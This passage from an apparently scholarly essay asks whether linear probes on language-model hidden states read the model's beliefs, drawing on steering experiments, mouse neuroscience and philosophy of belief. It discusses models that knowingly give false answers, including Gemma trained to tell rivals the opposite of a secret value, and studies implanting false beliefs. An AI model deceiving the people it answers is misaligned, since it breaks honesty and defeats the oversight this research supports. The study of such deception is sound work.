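| The model sincerely says that bats are blind | False | True | True |
| The model says so but believes otherwise | False | False | True |

A probe that reads a model's beliefs must match the model's answers when the model is sincerely mistaken, but not when it lies. A test needs both kinds of cases, because a truth detector would also disagree with the lies, and a probe that reads only the model's answers would also match the sincere mistakes.

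### What following the model costs in accuracy

Each time a model believes a wrong answer and the probe gives the same answer, the probe looks more like it is reading the model's beliefs. But the probe also gets that question wrong, so its accuracy advantage over the model's own answers must come from other questions.

Suppose a model gets 70 of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and sincerely believes 20 of its 30 wrong answers. A probe that follows it on those 20 can't score more than 80. In general, if a is the model's answer accuracy and f is the share of all questions on which the probe follows it into error, then:

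surplus ≤ 1 − a − f

Here the model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and makes sincere mistakes on 20, so a probe that reads its beliefs can have a surplus of at most 10 points (1 − 0.70 − 0.20). A probe that scores 95 on these questions gets only five wrong, so it must answer correctly on at least 15 of the 20 sincere mistakes, and it misreads the model's beliefs each time it does.

A probe that reads beliefs can improve on the model's answers only for the other ten wrong answers, where the model either believed the right answer or had no settled view. Tan and colleagues' probes did best on errors that varied between attempts, and Orgad and colleagues' gains came partly from questions that the model sometimes answered correctly. Hidden knowledge is most plausible on these questions. But errors that varied between attempts became rarer as Tan and colleagues' models grew, while the self-consistent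 ones remained. If that trend continues, a probe that reads beliefs should have a smaller advantage over the answers of larger models.

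## Whether the model uses what the probe reads

A probe gains accuracy over a model only on questions that the probe gets right and the model gets wrong. On those questions, whatever the probe read did not decide the model's answer. So if beliefs have to help guide behaviour, what the probe read on those questions is least likely to be a belief.

The obvious reply is that a belief can be outweighed on one occasion and still guide its holder on others. A boy who ate the last piece of cake and denies it still believes that he ate it. The belief guides other things he does, such as hiding the plate, and it even guides the lie, because he has to know what happened to know what to deny.

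This reply works well for lies but less well for sincere mistakes. If a model has no reason to hide the right answer and still gives the wrong one, anyone who says it believes the right answer has to find some other behaviour that the belief guides.

A state can also affect the probability of an answer without changing which answer the model gives. The model that answered YES to all 1,200 logic questions still tended to give YES a higher probability when the conclusion was valid. A researcher who looked only at the chosen word would miss this.

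### Changing the hidden state

Herrmann and Levinstein's use condition requires only that a model tend to use a representation in a role appropriate for belief, so a few exceptions don't rule out a belief. To test whether a model meets this condition, researchers alter its hidden state and see how the output changes.

In one example, a user going out in the rain asks whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple, and the model recommends the umbrella. Researchers then shift the model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" from true towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation as a belief.

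The example is hypothetical, but it sets a higher standard than most real experiments. Marks and Tegmark asked a model whether a statement was true, switched the supposed truth value in its hidden states, and checked whether the probabilities of "True" and "False" changed. A state that controlled only those two words would pass their test but fail the umbrella test, in which the model gives advice rather than judging whether a statement is true.

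Testing whether a model uses a representation is harder for beliefs than for grammar. If researchers change a model's representation of "People" from plural to singular, the next word should change from "are" to "is". Changing a belief has no such fixed effect, because the result depends on what else is guiding the model. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that true beliefs help both a truthful model and a deceptive one, even though the two will behave very differently.

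### The same shift for every question

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, tried to make models express what probes could read. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, they reported that probes were about 40 points more accurate than the answers LLaMA-7B generated. Their best single probe was right 83.3% of the time. But the comparison favors the probe, which only had to judge proposed answers and would have been right about half the time by guessing, while the model had to write its own.

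The probes read the outputs of attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. Li and colleagues picked the heads where probes were most accurate. While the model was writing, they shifted those heads' outputs in the direction from the average for false answers to the average for true ones. In Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, the share of true answers rose from 32.7% to 66.6%. A score that also rewards informative answers rose from 32.5% to 65.1%.

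The shift was the same for every question, so it couldn't have contained the answers. Any facts that Alpaca got right only after the shift must have come from Alpaca. This makes the result better evidence for hidden knowledge than a probe's accuracy alone.

But the shift may have changed the kind of answer the model gave more than the facts it used. A more cautious model would do well on a test of misconceptions, where "I have no comment" counts as true, though not as informative. Li and colleagues also checked whether the models assigned the highest probability to a true answer from a set of possible answers. On this multiple-choice measure, Alpaca improved only from 27.8% to 31.9%. In a comparison that used fewer training questions, LLaMA-7B's true answers rose from 31.6% to 49.1%, while its multiple-choice accuracy went from 25.7% to 25.9%. Caution probably doesn't explain all of the improvement,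 because the same shift raised LLaMA-7B's accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, from 35.7% to 40.2%.

The probe's own weights also gave a poor direction for the shift. When Li and colleagues moved the outputs of LLaMA-7B's heads along those weights, the combined score rose from 30.5% to 34.8%. It rose to 42.3% when they used the difference between the averages, and to 31.2% when they used a random direction.

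### Writing the probe's verdict into the answer

Park and colleagues, who trained one probe to predict the right option and another to predict the model's choice, used a more targeted method. For each question, they read off the scores that the first probe gave to the options. They then moved the hidden state by the smallest amount that would make the second probe give the same scores. They also tried a fixed shift, similar to Li and colleagues' method. These are the accuracies, with the best of three versions of the realignment:

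| Model and test | Unaltered model | Fixed shift | Realigned | Probe for the right option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TruthfulQA | 56.7% | 62.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, age stereotypes | 59.9% | 65.8% | 76.8% | 89.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, school maths | 32.6% | 32.9% | 36.6% | 36.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, TruthfulQA | 58.8% | 61.1% | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, age stereotypes | 83.2% | 84.3% | 85.5% | 92.5% |

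Realignment recovered most of the probe's advantage for Llama on TruthfulQA, but only about a quarter of it for Qwen.

However, this method would work even if the model had never reached the right verdict. If a researcher wrote the probe's majority vote into the three-cue model in place of the one cue it follows, the model's accuracy would rise from 70% to 78.4%, although the model had never computed that vote. Writing in verdicts from an answer key would raise it to 100%.

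Park and colleagues' gains therefore show that the directions they changed help control the answer, but not that the model was using the directions the other probe read, because the method doesn't show what would happen if those changed. The converse experiment would be more informative. It would reverse the verdict along the directions that predict the right option, hold the directions that predict the model's choice fixed at that layer, and test whether later layers changed the answer.

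The fixed shift produced about a third of the gain for Llama on TruthfulQA and on age stereotypes. Because it can't have supplied verdicts on particular questions, that part of the gain is better evidence about what the model already had. But the shift might simply favour cautious options, which could raise the score on the stereotype test, where "undetermined" is correct about half the time.

If the model had a general judgment of what is true that failed to reach its answers, one repair should work in many settings. Park and colleagues found that directions from one test usually helped little on another, with some exceptions among tests that needed similar skills. They also found that when Qwen wrote its own answers instead of choosing from a list, the TruthfulQA realignment raised its accuracy only from 41.7% to 44.2%.

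### When steering fails

Researchers call this kind of shift "steering", and it often fails to fix wrong answers. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports tests of seven ways to choose a steering direction, including using the probe's weights. None consistently improved success on new questions, though the tests were small.

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied cases where Llama-3.1-8B reasoned its way to a wrong answer on a medical question that it answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts. A probe could tell these errors from other errors 71.6% of the time, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu then tried 29 forms of steering on 1,273 questions, and accuracy barely changed. Taking the most common of ten answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, so the model's own outputs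 contained a correction that steering couldn't produce.

Liu also erased the difference between the average hidden states for right answers and for these errors. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points, whereas erasing random directions had almost no effect. The model was evidently using something along that direction. Pushing along it didn't help, but that doesn't rule out that the model uses what the probe reads. Liu's explanation is that the signal for these errors overlaps heavily with information the model needs for the task, so a push disturbs both.

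Another reason for failure is that the best direction for reading a state may not be the best one for changing it. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers. The first is the model's verdict t, which is +1 or −1, plus some noise n, and the second is the noise alone:

h₁ = t + n

h₂ = n

The best probe, with weights (1, −1), subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the noise and leaves t. But a change of verdict affects only the first number, so the average states for true and false statements differ along (1, 0). Steering along the probe's weights also changes the second number, which doesn't depend on the verdict.

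Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested this in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a range of directions, from a probe trained to separate two classes to the difference between the classes' average activations, and compared them at steering strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For both truthfulness and sentiment, the best steering directions were closer to the difference between averages than the best probes were. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. A failed attempt to steer with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores what the probe reads.

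In Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals, for example, Gemma gave rivals the opposite of the secret value every time after training. It must have used the true value, because it couldn't otherwise have been wrong so reliably. A probe read that value perfectly from one direction, yet small pushes along that direction never made Gemma tell a rival the truth in 1,000 conversations per condition. The intervention didn't change how Gemma used the information, even though Gemma was using it.

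Steering can also show that a probe has found doubt rather than a belief in the right answer. Sadeghi and Becker asked models trivia questions and let them reply "I don't know". They then steered the models towards "unknown", a direction that separated questions a model never got right in six attempts from the rest. The rate of "I don't know" replies rose by 18–44 percentage points for uncertain errors, which varied between attempts, but by only 2–5 points for confident errors, which the model kept repeating. Steering rarely produced the right answer, even where the model had given it in another attempt.

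A model can therefore use a signal that it may be wrong without having settled on the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, seriously doubting "yes" is close to leaning towards "no". But when the question is who wrote a novel, a probe that detects doubt can correctly classify the model's answer as wrong even if the model has no other author in mind.

### The same puzzle in brains

Neuroscientists also train linear classifiers on brain activity, and they too have found more information in it than behaviour would suggest. In *High precision coding in visual cortex*, Stringer, Michaelos and colleagues (2021) recorded up to 50,000 neurons at once in mice looking at striped images. They could distinguish stripe angles only 0.35° apart using a weighted sum of the neurons' activity. In another laboratory's behavioural tests, mice could distinguish angles only if they differed by about 29° or more.

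Stringer and colleagues conclude that later processing, not noise in the visual cortex, limits the mice's performance. *Noisy solo neurons show consistency in groups* (Janelia Research Campus, 2021) reports that Marius Pachitariu, who co-led the work, rejected the assumption that "if your neurons know what the correct stimulus is, then you should know too". But the researchers note that mice may use the finer information for something other than the behaviour tested, such as a first step in another computation.

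The size of the gap may depend on how researchers measure it. Other studies found a closer match between neurons and behaviour, and Pachitariu suspects this is because they recorded fewer neurons. In *A Sparse Probabilistic Code Underlies the Limits of Behavioral Discrimination*, Sriram, Li and colleagues (2019) found that visual neurons in mice responded rarely and unreliably to images at the limit of what the mice could perceive.

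Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017), in *Decoding the Brain*, argue against what they call the decoder's dictum, the idea that decoding information from brain activity is strong evidence that the activity represents it. They describe linear classifiers as "informationally greedy" because these use any difference that helps, whether or not the brain uses it. In a brain-imaging experiment they cite, a classifier identified the direction of motion with 86% accuracy from the primary visual cortex and 65% from an area that specialises in motion. Judging by accuracy would therefore have identified the wrong area as the specialist.

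In another experiment they discuss, people had to tell shapes apart while researchers scanned their brains. Classifiers could read a shape's category from early visual areas whether or not the person answered correctly, but from a later area, the lateral occipital complex, only when the person answered correctly. This suggests that people were relying on the information in the later area.

By this standard, a probe that is right when the model is wrong is less likely to be reading what guides the model. A probe whose accuracy hardly falls on the model's errors resembles the classifier for the early visual areas. This is only suggestive, because Ritchie and colleagues don't think a link with behaviour is enough to establish representation either. They would want a psychologically plausible account of how the rest of the brain uses the information. For example, a classifier's score might predict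 how quickly people respond, with borderline cases taking longer. Similarly, a truth probe's score would need to predict how confident the model is and what it does next, not just whether the statement is true.

The comparison with mice supports the limited conclusion that a simple classifier can read information very accurately from a system whose behaviour doesn't reflect it. We wouldn't say that a mouse believes some stripes are at 45° and not 46° just because its visual cortex distinguishes the two angles.

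Language models differ from mice in other respects. The angle of the stripes is already in the image that reaches the mouse's eye, whereas the words "Hartford is the capital of Connecticut" don't show whether the sentence is true. A model can separate true sentences of this kind from false ones only by using what it has learned, so a truth signal in its hidden states is evidence of more processing. Training adjusts a model's weights according to how they affect its predictions, so a signal that took training to produce probably helped to predict some text, although it could be a by-product of something else.

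Researchers can also change any number in a model's hidden state and rerun the model on the same question, which nobody can do with a mouse's brain. This makes it easier to test whether a model uses a signal than whether a brain does, though steering alone often gives an unclear answer.

### Beliefs and subdoxastic states

Information can help produce someone's judgements without being something she believes. Stich (1978) gives the example of grammar in *Beliefs and Subdoxastic States*. Most speakers can tell at once whether a sentence is grammatical but can't say how. Their judgements probably depend on stored information about the rules of their language, yet it would be odd to say that they believe rules they have never heard of. Stich calls such states subdoxastic, meaning below the level of belief.

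He identifies two features that beliefs have and these states lack. The first is access. If we ask a cooperative person about something she believes, she will generally say that she believes it, and she can become conscious of believing it. The second is inferential integration, which means that a belief can combine with almost any other belief to produce new ones. Suppose you believe that if a certain grammatical rule holds, then the linguist Noam Chomsky is seriously mistaken. If you also believe that the rule holds, you will probably infer that Chomsky is mistaken. You won't infer this if your brain merely stores the rule and uses it to process sentences.

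The verdicts that give a probe its extra accuracy seem to fail the test of access, since the model gives a different answer when asked. (The test here concerns only what the model reports, not whether it is conscious of anything.) But Stich applies his rule only to people who have no motive to deceive, so it doesn't cover a model that lies. He would also be more willing to count a state as a belief if some mechanism were actively blocking access to it. A strong habit of saying YES might be such a mechanism, as it can keep a difference in the output scores from showing in the answers.

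Asking again in a better way doesn't always settle whether the belief was there before. Stich discusses an experiment in which men saw two photographs of the same woman, one retouched to enlarge her pupils. They found her more attractive in the retouched one but couldn't say why. Some of them might have noticed the pupils if asked. Stich thinks it more natural to say that the question would have led them to form a belief than that it would have revealed one they already had. A model that gives the right answer only after some reasoning or a few worked examples may likewise have formed its belief while reasoning or reading the examples.

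Inferential integration offers a more promising test. Suppose a model names the wrong record label for a band, while a probe favours the right one. Researchers could tell the model that one label's records go on the top shelf and the other's on the bottom, then ask where to put the band's album. They would swap the shelves in half of the trials to cancel out any preference for "top". They would also need other tasks, such as deciding whom to ask for permission to use a song, because a belief should affect many kinds of decision.

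If the model's decisions followed the label it gave in its answer, the state the probe reads would be subdoxastic at best. If they followed the probe's output across many tasks, the model would be treating the right label as a fact despite its answer. Researchers could then edit the hidden states to reverse the probe's output and check whether the decisions reversed too, in case the two had agreed only by coincidence.

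Stich's test can be met to different degrees, and a model's stated answers may not fully meet it either. *Against Intellectualist Theories of Belief* makes a similar objection about people, arguing that the states behind what we say are less sophisticated than they seem, and that other states are more sophisticated than they seem. Davidson and colleagues' models accepted two incompatible cures for the same disease, which shows how poorly integrated a model's statements can be. A fair comparison would therefore test whether the probe's verdict or the model's answer better predicts what the model goes on to do.

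Slocum and colleagues' models came closest to passing such a test, because they used the false baking temperature in tasks that didn't involve judging whether it was true. But the truth probes mostly classified the false claims implanted in those models as true. This is evidence that a probe can read beliefs, but not that it can do so while being more accurate than the model's answers.
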